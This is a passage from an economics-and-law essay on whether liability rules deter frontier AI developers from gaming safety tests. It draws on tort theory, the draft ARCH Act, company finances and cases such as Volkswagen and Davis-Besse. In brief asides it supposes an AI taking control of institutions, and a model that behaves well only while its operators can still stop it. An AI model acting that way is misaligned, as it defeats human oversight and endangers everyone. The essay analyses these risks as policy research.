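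Weil and Shavell would both deal with this by subsidising activities that benefit outsiders. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not stop a model from refusing useful questions, because the developer would receive the money anyway and each refusal would still reduce the damages it expects to pay. The government would have to tie the subsidy to particular kinds of answer, which would require much expertise.

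Even if the objection is right, a strictly liable developer has no new reason to game its tests. Negligence protects useful models by exempting careful developers from liability, so it works only if the court can tell who was careful. If the court trusted the test, a developer that gamed it would release its model and make $100 million. Society would lose $70 million, because the expected harm of $200 million plus the cost of gaming would outweigh the $140 million of benefits. These amounts are invented, but losing a useful model is not necessarily worse than releasing a dangerous one.

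Judges can protect useful products more bluntly by ruling that the company owed the victim no duty of care. Ramakrishnan thinks they should perhaps do this often in misuse cases. OpenAI is asking for such a ruling in a Florida federal court, where a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged a 2025 mass shooting. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. When a judge accepts such an argument, the case ends before anyone examines the developer's tests.

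The benefits to outsiders also vary with the kind of harm. Refusing medical questions affects many people, whereas very few have a legitimate need for help designing a new pathogen. Cybersecurity is harder to judge, because attackers and the engineers who repair flaws use the same skills to find them. Ramakrishnan expects that releasing a model with such skills may often do more good than harm once many others have them.

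### Letting the jury infer carelessness

Ramakrishnan accepts that ordinary negligence is too hard for some victims to prove and proposes a malfunction rule. If a model behaves in a clearly flawed way, for example by urging a user to commit suicide, a jury should be allowed to infer from that behaviour alone that the developer was careless, and to find for the victim. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it was careful. Courts already allow similar inferences in other accidents under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself").

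The running example shows why such an inference can be sound. A developer that games its test is ten times as likely to cause a disaster as one that does the real work. If one developer in ten gamed its tests, those developers would cause just over half of all disasters. A civil court normally requires only that a claim be more likely true than not. For real models, nobody knows how much gaming raises the risk or how common it is.

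Even a rule that sometimes holds careful developers liable could make gaming the tests unprofitable. Suppose that victims normally win against 40% of the developers that gamed their tests and none of the careful ones. Gaming then costs $90 million on average, less than the $100 million cost of real safety. If the malfunction rule let victims win against 80% of the developers that gamed their tests and 30% of the careful ones, gaming would cost an average of $170 million and real safety $106 million.

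Under either version of the rule, the developer could still defend itself with its test results, and a jury might accept a gamed score as proof of care. But the developer would now have to explain why the model failed despite passing the tests.

The rule also covers misuse less well than it covers a model that acts badly on its own. Ramakrishnan suggests that courts could define a malfunction as behaviour that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it, or that clearly violates what people expect of a safe model. A model that steals money unprompted fits either description, but one that gives good programming help to a hacker who has hidden their purpose probably fits neither, because it is working as intended. Dangerous-capability tests mainly measure how much a model could help someone do harm, so many of the disasters they are meant to prevent could fall outside the rule.

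### The cost of insuring the same loss twice

Mark Geistfeld, a tort scholar at New York University, argued in 2026 that strict liability duplicates insurance costs. Many victims already have health or property insurance. If developers must also pay for those losses, they need insurance of their own, and users pay for it through higher prices. A negligence rule avoids much of this expense because a careful developer owes nothing.

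In the example, a careful developer that is strictly liable expects to pay $20 million in damages. Suppose duplicate insurance and legal costs add half as much again, or $10 million. A developer that games its test instead of doing the real work leaves society $90 million worse off, so strict liability would be worth the extra $10 million per developer if it stopped more than one developer in nine from gaming. This calculation leaves out the legal costs of negligence, which can be higher per case because the two sides must also argue about whether the developer took enough care.

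The objection is stronger for everyday injuries than for catastrophes. If one piece of bad medical advice injures a patient, the patient's health insurer will usually cover the treatment. After a disaster with $20 billion of losses, many victims would have less insurance than they needed, so damages would duplicate less of what insurers pay. Courts could keep negligence for ordinary harms and apply strict liability only to very large ones.

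### A strict rule for catastrophes only

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published a model bill along these lines in July 2026. Its author, Tsalidis, in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), argues that a single failure of a frontier model could cause more damage than any victim or insurer could absorb. The bill, Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, is a draft for US states to adopt. It would make frontier developers strictly liable when their models cause any of the following:

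- the deaths of 100 or more people
- substantial injury or illness to 500 or more people
- more than $1 billion of property damage
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid

The first three totals can build up over twelve months, and the deaths and injuries can come from several models under one developer's control. Adam Raine's death would not meet the threshold alone, but it would together with 99 other deaths caused by the same company's models within a year.

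Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could draw a clear line around abnormally dangerous capabilities, because the abilities to launch a cyberattack, find flaws in complex software and find flaws in simple software differ mainly in degree. The ARCH Act largely avoids this difficulty by basing liability on the harm that occurred. The draft's findings also state that liability does not depend on fault, a defect or compliance with industry practice, so passing a test would be no defence. If the $20 billion loss in the example were property damage, gaming the metric would cost the developer $210 million and real safety would cost $120 million, the same as under full strict liability.

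An accident that killed 60 people would normally still be judged under a negligence standard, where a gamed score might work as a defense. A developer can rarely be sure that an accident will stay below the threshold, but a developer that expected mostly small accidents would have less reason to avoid gaming the score.

The draft makes all the frontier developers that contributed to a model jointly liable, so victims can collect the full amount from any of them. The one that pays can then recover from the others according to how much each contributed to the harm. The factors the draft lists for dividing liability do not include how careful each developer was, so a high safety score would not reduce its share. A developer that lets another frontier company build on its model would have reason to check that company's tests, because it could have to pay the full amount if that company went bankrupt.

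Under special rules, a developer that publishes its model's weights (the numbers that let anyone run or modify the model) would be strictly liable for five years after release for catastrophes caused by the model or by versions others derive from it. This matters for gaming because a test of the original model may reveal little about what a modified version can do. A developer liable for modified versions would have reason to test how easily someone could remove the safeguards.

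When a developer has published a model's weights, however, the draft covers only "reasonably foreseeable" harm. If the model had scored low on a test for help with biological weapons, the developer could argue that an attack using it was not foreseeable, and the jury would again have to decide whether to trust the score. Legislators could rule out this argument by specifying that any kind of harm the regulator tests for counts as foreseeable, whatever the model scored.

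## What happens when the harm is larger than the developer can pay?

A company cannot pay out more than it has. Once the harm from a disaster exceeds a developer's assets, further harm does not increase the damages it expects to pay, so gaming a metric can become profitable again even under strict liability.

### The judgment-proof problem

A judgment-proof defendant cannot pay the damages a court would award. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) modeled how such a defendant behaves. Someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm will act as if the harm could be only $30,000. An electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of losses, because it would never have to pay most of them. It may then spend too little on running the plant safely. In Shavell's model of strict liability, an injurer with very few assets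 takes no care at all, and above that level care increases with assets.

A firm with assets $A$ that might cause harm $H$ therefore considers only the smaller of the two. In the running example, the chance of a $20 billion disaster is 0.1% after real safety work and 1% after gaming the test. A developer with only $5 billion therefore expects to pay $5 million in damages if it does the safety work and $50 million if it games the test. Adding the cost of passing the test brings the totals to $105 million for safety work and $60 million for gaming, so gaming is cheaper.

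| Developer's assets | Total with real safety | Total with gaming |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $101 million | $20 million |
| $5 billion | $105 million | $60 million |
| $10 billion | $110 million | $110 million |
| $20 billion or more | $120 million | $210 million |

A developer breaks even between gaming the test and doing the real work when it has $10 billion to pay for harm. With $9 billion it would game the test, but with $11 billion it would do the real work, even though it could pay for only a little over half of the harm.

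Victims may also fail to collect from a developer that has plenty of money, for instance because they cannot prove that its model caused the harm. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, point out that economists have often treated these "disappearing defendants" and judgment-proof ones as the same thing, and propose keeping them apart. If victims recover with probability $q$, the developer prefers real safety only when, in billions of dollars,

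$$q \times \min\{A, H\} \ge 10$$

A developer with $12.5 billion would need to expect victims to succeed 80% of the time. The figure falls to 50% for a developer with $20 billion and stays there for richer ones, because the harm is only $20 billion. The difference between escaping claims and being unable to pay them matters most for very large harms. A developer that expects to escape half of all claims still counts half of each extra dollar of harm, but one that is already bankrupt counts none of it.

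Judgment-proof firms have especially little reason to take precautions that only limit the size of a catastrophe. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, gives the example of an extra concrete shell around a reactor core, which would help only in accidents that would bankrupt the owner anyway. An AI developer with $30 billion might be able to release a model to a small group of users first, so that a hidden fault would do $50 billion of harm instead of $200 billion. Either amount would bankrupt the developer, so liability gives it no reason to limit the first release. If a regulator scored developers on how quickly they could withdraw a faulty model, liability would also do little to stop this developer from gaming the score.

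### Negligence near insolvency

Ramakrishnan gives an example to show why negligence would work better than strict liability when damages could bankrupt the developer. Suppose a developer with less than $1 trillion can release a model in a way that carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion of property damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, it has no reason to choose the safer release, because it would lose everything in either disaster. Under negligence, the safer release might persuade a jury that the developer took reasonable care, which would let it keep its assets. If it has $500 billion and the safer release raises its chance of escaping liability after a disaster by 20 percentage points, that increase is worth an expected $1 billion to it.

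Shavell's 1986 model gives the same ranking, because a careful firm owes nothing under negligence. In the running example, if a court could see the developer's true care, the break-even would fall from $10 billion of assets to $9 billion. A developer with $5 billion would still game the test, since gaming would cost $60 million and real safety would cost $100 million. Shavell found that under negligence, a firm with low enough assets prefers to be careless and risk bankruptcy.

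In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets chooses among three safety regimes to prevent a $200 billion catastrophe, which would have a 2% chance of happening if the developer did nothing.

| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Cost plus expected harm | Developer's total if liable | Developer's total if not liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2,010 million | $60 million | $10 million |
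| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1,050 million | $75 million | $50 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million | $200 million |

Under strict liability, the developer would choose the basic regime. A negligence rule could give it reason to choose the advanced regime, which costs $40 million more than the basic one but could save it $50 million in expected damages if the court accepted that regime as reasonable care. Ramakrishnan says that negligence would give the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive regime too, but that regime costs $190 million more than the basic one, and a favourable verdict still cannot save the developer more than $50 million. If the court insisted on the comprehensive regime, which is the best of the three for society, the developer would choose the basic one and accept that it was negligent.

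The ranking of the two rules also depends on whether care takes effort or money. In Shavell's model, it takes effort. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, found that when care costs money, strict liability produces more care than negligence. Safety work at an AI company costs money, and victims can't collect money the developer has already spent. Treating care as spending changes each total in the running example by only about $0.1 million, so negligence keeps its small advantage there, but it does not always have one.

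A gamed metric is a bigger problem for Ramakrishnan's argument. The $1 billion incentive in the trillion-dollar example applies to anything that improves the developer's chances with a jury. If a gamed test score costing $10 million improved them by the same 20 percentage points, the developer could buy the score and still choose the more dangerous release. In the running example, if a court recognises gaming with probability $d$, a developer facing negligence liability needs assets of $9 billion divided by $d$ before it prefers real safety. If $d$ is one half, that is $18 billion, compared with $10 billion under strict liability.

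Uncertainty about verdicts may lead a firm to take more care, but mostly care it can prove it took. Shavell (2002) describes a doctor who listens carefully to a patient's heart and then orders an unnecessary electrocardiogram because a court can easily verify it. Since being wrongly found negligent costs so much, people facing uncertain verdicts often take more care than the law requires, which supports Ramakrishnan's case. But Shavell adds that firms may do little about risks for which a court would have hardly any evidence. For example, a developer can easily show a jury a test score, but the jury may have no evidence that an engineer decided not to investigate an odd result.

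### Gambling for resurrection

A company close to ruin may take larger risks than its remaining assets would suggest. Economists call this gambling for resurrection. If the gamble succeeds, the owners keep what is left after the company pays its debts. If it fails, they lose a company that was about to fail anyway, and its creditors and accident victims bear the rest of the loss.

Suppose a developer has $5 billion and must pay $8 billion in bills by the end of the year. If it tests its new model honestly, the release will be delayed and is certain to earn $2 billion, which is not enough to save the company. If it games the tests and releases the model early, it has a 15% chance of earning $10 billion and otherwise earns nothing. The early release earns less on average, $1.5 billion, but it is the only option that could leave the owners with anything, since it gives them a 15% chance of keeping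 $7 billion after the bills are paid.

Suppose the early release also carries a 1% chance of a $20 billion disaster. This adds $200 million of expected harm to other people but only about $10 million of expected cost to the owners, because they have something to lose only if the gamble has paid off. For a developer with $5 billion and no debts, the same risk would have an expected cost of $50 million. A regulator who looks only at a developer's cash could therefore overestimate how well the threat of damages will deter it.

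An accident can leave a healthy company unable to pay for further harm. Once the claims from one disaster exceed everything a developer owns, the damages from another would cost its owners nothing. The developer might keep selling its other models to pay its lawyers while the safeguards on those models got worse.

Competition might have a similar effect on a company that still has plenty of money. Trout describes an aggressive race for market share in which industry leaders speak of the stakes in existential terms. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic, in the prospectus it filed before selling shares to the public, warns that it will lose to its rivals if it does not get AI to improve AI. A developer that expects to fail unless it wins such a race could start gambling well before its money runs out. The temptation should be weaker than in a company facing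 bankruptcy, because the owners of a solvent company would lose its remaining value if the gamble failed.

### How much could developers pay?

In December 2025, Trout asked whether AI companies could pay a sudden liability of $20 billion. The figure is roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for a single company, not an estimate of what an AI disaster would cost. Trout concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay, while several startups probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic might survive by raising more money if a disaster did not scare off their investors.

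Anthropic has since become much richer and could now pay $20 billion several times over. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that it had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments and earned $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026. At the end of June it held more cash than any company outside banking except Google and Berkshire Hathaway, according to *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026). *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (Inquisitr, 2026) reports that it raised another $81.3 billion in November by selling shares.

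Trout also thought xAI could probably pay, partly because Elon Musk backed it. SpaceX now owns xAI, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), and Inquisitr reports that SpaceX raised $85.7 billion in its June share sale. That money would help victims only if they could recover damages from SpaceX as the parent company. OpenAI's ability to pay is harder to assess from outside because it has not yet sold shares to the public, though Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects it to do so in 2027.

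Smaller developers may still be judgment-proof for a harm of this size. In mid-2025, Cohere had annualised revenue of about $100 million and Mistral about $30 million. Even if Cohere's revenue had grown twentyfold since then, a $20 billion liability would equal ten years of revenue.

Even if a developer has large cash reserves, its victims may have to share them with other creditors. Tully counts $630 billion of contracts for computing capacity and equipment in Anthropic's filing, of which about $441 billion is non-cancellable. Suppose a developer with $200 billion went bankrupt owing $441 billion to suppliers and $200 billion to the victims of a disaster. If they all shared its assets in proportion to their claims, the victims would receive about $62 billion, or 31% of what they were owed. They would probably receive more, because suppliers could sell the unused capacity to someone else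 and claim less. The split would not affect the developer's incentive to be careful, however, since its owners would lose everything regardless of how the assets were divided.

Owners may have much more to lose than victims could collect. Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, reports a valuation of $1.5 trillion, most of which reflects the future profits investors hope for. Trout criticises the standard model for ignoring future profits, privileges a company might lose in bankruptcy, and goals other than money. Suppose the developer in the running example has $5 billion in assets but its owners expect another $15 billion in profits. Bankruptcy would then cost them $20 billion, so real safety would again be cheaper than gaming. Some of this deterrent would exist without liability, though, because customers might abandon a developer after a disaster even if nobody sued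 it.

Trout concludes that judgment-proofness is not the industry's main distortion, which was a surprise because Trout had earlier argued the opposite. Trout asks whether the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash at all times, or even $80 billion, and guesses that they would not. Overconfidence and the race for market share seem more important. This is only an intuition, but the new figures strengthen Trout's conclusion for disasters costing around $20 billion, since Anthropic is no longer one of the developers whose ability to pay is in doubt. They are much less informative about a disaster costing $1 trillion, which even the richest developers could struggle to pay for.

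### Harm that the developer can pay for

If the developer can pay for the whole harm, limited assets do not weaken the backstop. For a $20 billion disaster, a developer with Anthropic's cash has as much reason to choose real safety as it would under full liability. It may still game the test if it expects victims to lose in court or badly underestimates the risk, but having more money would not change that.

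Whether a developer can pay for a disaster depends on its assets, so one remedy in Shavell's 2002 work is to bar companies with too few assets from the activity. In the running example, a minimum of $10 billion would be enough to make gaming the metric unprofitable, provided victims always recovered damages. But Shavell warns that the rule is blunt because it can exclude a company whose work would bring large benefits and do little expected harm. It would also keep many small AI companies out of the market, including careful ones.

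### Harm beyond the developer's assets

Liability can still prevent gaming when the harm is far larger than the developer's assets. Suppose the disaster in the running example would cost $2 trillion and the developer has $200 billion. The developer would take only a tenth of the harm into account. Even so, gaming the test would save it $90 million but add $1.8 billion to its expected damages, so it would do the real safety work.

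The weakness appears when safety is expensive. Lowering the chance of this disaster by 0.9 percentage points is worth $18 billion to society but only $1.8 billion to the developer. If passing the test honestly cost $5 billion more than gaming it, the developer would game it, even though the extra spending would prevent $18 billion in expected harm. Even a very rich developer may therefore be a poor judge of whether to delay a model for a year. Liability would also give it no reason to reduce the damage from a disaster that would bankrupt it either way.

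Shavell's 1983 model suggests relying on regulation alone at this point. If firms have few enough assets or are unlikely enough to be sued, adding liability to regulation brings no benefit, because it leads no firm to take more care than the regulator already requires. That conclusion assumes the regulator can see whether firms comply. If the regulator relies on a metric firms can game, even weak liability may be useful, as it is for the developer with $200 billion.

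Insurance could add to the money available, but only up to a limit. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic incident might cause losses beyond what insurers could cover.

### Harm that leaves nobody to sue or to pay

Anthropic also says in its filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Human extinction would leave no victims to sue and no courts to hear their claims. Victims also couldn't collect damages if an AI system took control of the institutions that enforce them, or if a disaster destroyed those institutions. In all these cases the probability of recovery is zero, so gaming the metric costs $90 million less than real safety, however rich the developer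 is. The developer's managers could lose their own lives, which gives them a reason to be careful even without liability, but that reason covers very few of the people at risk.

Liability for smaller disasters might still reduce this danger. Trout expects measures against catastrophes that humanity would survive to reduce the risk of extinction too, to the extent that the two are correlated. Suppose that one in ten of the disasters in the running example would cause extinction and the other nine would each cost $20 billion. A developer that could pay for the smaller disasters would save $162 million in expected damages by doing the real safety work, which costs an extra $90 million. If the work reduced both risks by the same proportion, it would also lower the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 0.01%, even though the developer could never be sued for causing extinction.

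Liability would give a developer no reason to spend even $1 million on a precaution that prevented only extinction, because the precaution would not reduce its expected damages. Some tests for loss of control may call for such precautions, because a model might behave well while its operators could still stop it, and so cause no smaller accidents for which anyone could sue. A developer that gamed such a test would save the full cost of passing it honestly without increasing the damages it expected to pay.

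## How have firms in other industries responded to liability for disasters?

No AI developer has had to pay for a disaster, so the evidence on how firms respond to liability comes from other industries. Oil drillers and manufacturers seem to take more care when they expect to pay for harm, but some firms pass the dangerous work to others that cannot pay for it. In two other cases, a corroded nuclear reactor and Volkswagen's diesel cars, surrogate metrics looked good while the danger or the pollution grew.

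### Texas drillers after a bonding law

An oil or gas well can leak into groundwater after it stops producing, so its operator is supposed to plug it. If the operator goes bankrupt first, the state is left to pay for plugging the "orphan" well. In June 2001, Texas passed a law requiring every operator to post a bond or a similar guarantee, so that someone else would pay if the operator did not. Sellers of these guarantees charged more to operators with weak finances or poor safety records.

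In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) used state records to measure the effects of the bond requirement. Each operator had to meet it when renewing its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. Because the state assigns the renewal months, Boomhower could compare the output of operators that already had bonds with that of similar operators that did not have them yet. Output fell by about 5% among the smallest 80% of firms.

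Many small firms left the industry altogether. Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* gives the share of firms that left in each year, counted from March to February:

| Firms by size | Year before the requirement | Year it took effect | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
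| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

Judgment-proof firms would be expected to react this way, while the largest firms, which could already pay for their wells, hardly reacted. Some of the small firms may have been close to leaving anyway, which would help explain why so few left the year after.

Firms leaving the industry abandoned about 16 wells a month before the requirement and about 3 a month afterwards. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 23%. Blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes from a well out of control, fell by about 69% relative to the number of active drilling rigs. Because a blowout is much harder to hide from inspectors than a rule violation, the fall in blowouts suggests that drilling became safer and that operators were not merely hiding violations.

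The blowout figure is also the least certain. Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to individual firms, so the estimate compares statewide totals before and after June 2001. Anything else that changed in Texas at that time could have affected it, although the state's other rule changes in 2001 and 2002 were mostly procedural. When Boomhower used neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison, the estimated fall shrank to 51%, with an uncertainty range from about 5% to almost 100%.

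Deterrence accounts for only part of the improvement in Texas drilling safety, because the law also changed which firms drilled. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), a summary of the study, the small drillers with the worst environmental records left the market and production moved to larger firms that followed the rules.

### Parent companies after *Bestfoods*

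A 1998 US Supreme Court ruling, *United States v. Bestfoods*, instead reduced some parent companies' liability. Under Superfund, the federal law on toxic waste sites, polluters must pay to clean up contaminated land. Before the ruling, if a subsidiary could not pay, courts in some parts of the country made its parent company pay whenever the parent controlled the subsidiary or, in some places, merely had the power to. Courts elsewhere protected parents unless they had abused the corporate form. *Bestfoods* extended roughly that protection nationwide.

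*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) compares plants in areas where a court ruling changed the law with plants in areas where the law stayed much the same. The data cover 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003, with an average of 2.8 plants each. After the ruling, plants whose parents gained protection from liability released 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground than the comparison group. Plants without a parent company, which the ruling should not have affected, showed no increase.

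The plants polluted more because they made fewer pollution-reducing improvements to their production processes, not because they produced more. Output and employment did not change noticeably. Akey and Appel estimate the fall in improvements at 15% to 35%, depending on the plants and the statistical controls. The fall was concentrated in subsidiaries with weak credit scores, where the parent was most likely to have faced a bill before the ruling.

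Investors seem to have noticed as well. Shares in the parent companies with the most to gain rose by about 1% more than those of other parents around the Supreme Court hearing, although investors did not react to the ruling itself.

The estimate for pollution is weaker than it looks. Nearly 85% of the records show no waste released into the ground, and zero has no logarithm, so Akey and Appel added one pound to every figure before taking logarithms. Cohn, Liu and Wardlaw (2022), in *Count (and Count-Like) Data in Finance*, show that this common method can get the direction of an effect wrong. They reran the simplest version of the test on the same data with a Poisson model, which can handle zeros directly. The estimate changed from an increase of about 5% to a decrease of about 5%, and the new estimate's margin of error ran from a 27% decrease to a 25% increase.

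Given that result, the data cannot support a confident claim that pollution rose. The ruling may still have affected pollution, because the margin of error easily includes the original estimate. This criticism does not apply to the finding on prevention, which is based only on whether a plant made an improvement and involves no logarithms. That finding is also more relevant to AI, because the argument for liability depends on firms spending more on real safety when they expect to pay for harm.

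Firms also reported the pollution data themselves. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could punish firms for false reports but not for high figures, which reduced the temptation to understate their pollution. A 1998 EPA audit found that firms' figures were within 3% of its own surveyors' estimates in most industries.

State laws provide a separate test, because only some states made polluters strictly liable for hazardous waste. In *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, Alberini and Austin found that strict liability reduced both the number and the severity of accidental releases, but only when their model allowed a state's releases to affect its choice of rule as well as the reverse. That adjustment is reasonable, because a state with many spills has more reason to adopt a strict law, but it makes the finding depend heavily on how they modelled that choice.

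### Passing the hazard to firms that cannot pay

A large firm can reduce its liability without reducing the harm by leaving dangerous work to a small firm. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for this practice in work that exposes people to substances whose effects take years to appear. A small employer may have closed by the time workers fall ill.

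Ringleb and Wiggins compared industries with different levels of hazard and found that small firms had multiplied in the more dangerous ones. They estimated that the wish to avoid liability raised the number of small corporations in the United States by about 20% between 1967 and 1980, and they linked the increase to changes in liability rules in the early 1970s.

Their study counts firms and does not track whether particular tasks moved from large companies to small ones. Small firms can enter a hazardous industry for ordinary reasons, such as a rise in prices after higher liability costs lead existing producers to cut output. Alberini and Austin also found that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes under strict liability, but that their number had not necessarily grown.

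In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026) tracked sales of oil and gas wells in California, Texas, Colorado and Pennsylvania (Ford School of Public Policy, *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks*, 2026). Wells that earned little were especially likely to be sold, and especially likely to go to firms with lower revenue. After a sale, a well produced about as much as similar wells but was less likely to be plugged. Not every unplugged well is a sign that a firm is evading liability, because some buyers may simply run old wells at lower cost, and sellers choose which wells to sell.

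*Too Liable To Regulate* (Macey, Baer and Drall, 2026) describes the result of such sales at Diversified Energy, which bought wells from Chevron, EQT and others. The company owned about 68,000 wells when the data were collected. Plugging them all would cost $3.3 billion to $3.8 billion, while the company's 2023 revenue was $1.05 billion. In 2021 Pennsylvania's regulator agreed that Diversified had to plug only 50 abandoned wells a year in the state. At that rate, it would take about 740 years to finish.

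Macey and colleagues argue that regulators hold back because strict enforcement could bankrupt the company and leave taxpayers responsible for the wells. A guarantee from another firm does not always solve this problem. In West Virginia, a company called Indemnity National guarantees about 70% of the bonds for cleaning up coal mines. When a mine operator it covered laid off its workers in 2020, the state chose not to collect on the bonds because it thought collecting would probably make Indemnity National insolvent. Macey and colleagues rely on two case studies and partly infer the regulators' motives. Still, the West Virginia case is a reason for caution about the good results in Texas, because a bond only works if the firm guaranteeing it can pay.

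### Davis-Besse

Liability for unplugged wells covers a harm that regulators can count. At Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant on the shore of Lake Erie in Ohio, the regulator was monitoring surrogate metrics for a harm that never occurred.

In March 2002, workers repairing cracked nozzles found that leaking boric acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving a hole the size of an American football. Only a stainless-steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick still held back the reactor's cooling water, which was at roughly 150 times atmospheric pressure.

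The NRC grades plants on performance indicators, from green for good to red for bad. Before the discovery, every indicator at Davis-Besse was green. One of them measured how much cooling water was leaking, but the leak that corroded through the lid was far too small to exceed the limit. NRC staff later estimated that the plant had about a 6 in 1,000 chance of core damage in the year before it shut down, 60 times the NRC's benchmark of 1 in 10,000.

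The indicators missed the corrosion without anyone having to game them, but the company did mislead the NRC about its inspections. In the autumn of 2001, the NRC wanted plants of this type to check for cracked nozzles by the end of the year. The owner's nuclear subsidiary, FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company, argued for more time and misrepresented how thoroughly it had inspected the lid in the past. The NRC let the reactor run until February.

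The NRC fined the company $5.45 million in 2005, the largest fine the agency had imposed until then. In 2006 the company agreed to pay another $28 million to avoid prosecution over the false statements. The plant stayed shut for two years, and repairs and replacement electricity cost about $600 million, 18 times the two penalties combined. Nobody was hurt, so no victims could claim damages.

The $600 million resembles liability in that the company bore a large loss because it had neglected safety. The prospect of that loss should have been a much stronger reason than any fine to clean and inspect the lid, which would have cost very little by comparison. The company's own investigation found that managers had concentrated on production and done the minimum needed to satisfy regulators. They apparently did not expect the loss, though photographs taken in 2000 showed rust-coloured acid deposits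 running down from the lid.

This is one plant, and other owners may have inspected their reactors carefully because they feared such a shutdown. But this plant's owner had a strong financial reason to check for problems that a good metric could miss, and it failed to do so even though its own files contained evidence of the danger.

### Volkswagen

Volkswagen deliberately gamed its emissions tests. To sell a diesel car in the United States, a manufacturer must show that the car stays under limits on nitrogen oxides, which form fine particles and ozone that damage people's lungs and hearts. Volkswagen wrote software that recognised laboratory tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only then. On the road, the cars released up to 40 times the permitted amount. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered this by driving the cars with measuring equipment, and the EPA publicly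 accused Volkswagen in September 2015.

The main American settlements of 2016 and 2017 came to about $19 billion:

| What Volkswagen agreed to pay for | Amount |
|---|---|
| Buying back or repairing cars and compensating their owners | up to $10.0 billion |
| Criminal fine | $2.8 billion |
| Projects to reduce nitrogen oxide pollution | $2.7 billion |
| Promoting electric and other zero-emission vehicles | $2.0 billion |
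| Civil penalties | $1.5 billion |

Most of this money was for the deception. Owners received compensation because Volkswagen had falsely marketed their cars as clean, and the criminal charges were for conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods using false statements. Only the $2.7 billion for pollution projects, about a seventh of the total, was meant to make up for the extra pollution, and none of it went to people who had fallen ill.

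Steven Barrett of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and colleagues estimated in 2015 that the extra pollution from about 480,000 Volkswagen cars would cause around 59 early deaths in the United States, at a cost to society of roughly $450 million. Nobody can identify the victims, because someone who dies of heart disease after years of breathing city air has inhaled exhaust from many thousands of vehicles. No family could prove that a Volkswagen caused a death, so liability for the ultimate harm would have cost the company almost nothing.

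If victims could have collected the full $450 million in estimated harm, Volkswagen would have owed a little over $900 per car, which might have been enough to make honest pollution controls the cheaper choice. Because they could not, the financial deterrent had to come from penalties for cheating on the test and from claims by deceived customers. Those were far larger than the estimated harm. But penalties for gaming a test deter only firms that expect someone to check, and Volkswagen had cheated for years before anyone outside the company measured its cars on the road.

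Some harms from AI, such as a slow rise in fraud to which several companies' models contribute, would be as hard to trace as the harms from exhaust. A regulator would need to punish false test results directly in these cases, because developers would not end up paying damages.

### How much carries over to AI?

The Texas evidence is good because there were many firms and harms were frequent. Boomhower could follow thousands of operators and count the wells they abandoned each month. A liability law for frontier AI might apply to only five developers. If all five gamed their tests and each ran a 1% yearly risk of disaster, as in the running example, there would be a 61% chance of no disaster in ten years. If all five did real safety work, the chance would be 95%. A legislature could therefore learn very little about whether its law was working from ten years without a disaster.

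Drillers also face a more predictable cost, since every well eventually needs plugging and an operator can look up roughly how much that costs. An AI developer has to imagine a disaster that has never happened and guess its probability, so the threat of damages will probably influence its decisions less than plugging costs influence a driller's. The comparison with drilling is closer for AI harms that occur often, such as bad medical advice or chatbot conversations that end in suicide, because developers could learn from each claim.

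For a disaster costing $20 billion, the richest AI developers are more like the big Texas drillers than the small ones, so requiring them to prove that they could pay would probably change little. Smaller developers might leave the market, as many small drillers did. In Texas, the small drillers' exit moved production to firms with better safety records. Nobody has shown that the largest AI developers are the most careful, so the same shift might not make AI safer.

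The reluctance that Macey and colleagues describe could well reappear with AI. If a government relied on one developer's models for defence or public services, officials might hesitate to enforce a safety rule or collect a judgment that could close the company. This is more likely when there are few developers, because no competitor could quickly take over the work.

Nuclear power is the industry most like frontier AI, because it has few operators, rare disasters and regulators who depend on surrogate metrics. Liability is also hardest to study statistically in this industry, because there have been too few accidents to compare.

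## Can damages for smaller accidents stand in for the catastrophe?

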